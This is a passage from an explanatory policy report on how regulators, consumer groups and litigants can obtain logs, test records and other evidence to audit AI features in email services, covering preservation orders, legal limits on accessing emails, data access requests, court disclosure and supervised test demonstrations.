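The authority should order the company to preserve its logs before asking for them, because routine deletion may remove them within weeks. It should then request the history of default settings, the model version and instructions used for each suggestion, lists of accounts in each stage of a rollout, users' error reports and the company's own tests for slant. To check that an off switch works, the authority needs server records for test accounts from before and after the tester used the switch.

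The contents of real emails are harder to obtain. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops an email provider from handing them over without a warrant or the consent of a sender or recipient. A civil agency such as the FTC can't get a criminal search warrant, but investigators can largely avoid the problem by using test accounts and volunteers. European authorities also have to respect the secrecy of communications, so they should ask for counts and test records before asking for anyone's emails.

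Consumer groups have no comparable powers, but their volunteers in the EU and UK can ask a company for a copy of their own personal data, which it normally has a month to provide. The aunt could do this too, though the company may struggle to confirm which messages are hers. Claimants in court can seek disclosure of evidence, but American plaintiffs generally have to get past a motion to dismiss first, which the original complaint in *Thele* did not. Disclosure can then be extensive. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

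An authority cannot obtain logs that nobody kept, whatever its legal powers. WhatsApp's sealed servers retain no copy of a summary, and summaries made on an iPhone may never reach Apple. Requiring the company to keep everything would remove the privacy these designs protect. It is better to have the company run test messages written by the authority through the current version while an inspector watches. Under the UK's digital markets law, the CMA can demand a specified test or demonstration of this kind, and can make a company keep information it would otherwise discard.
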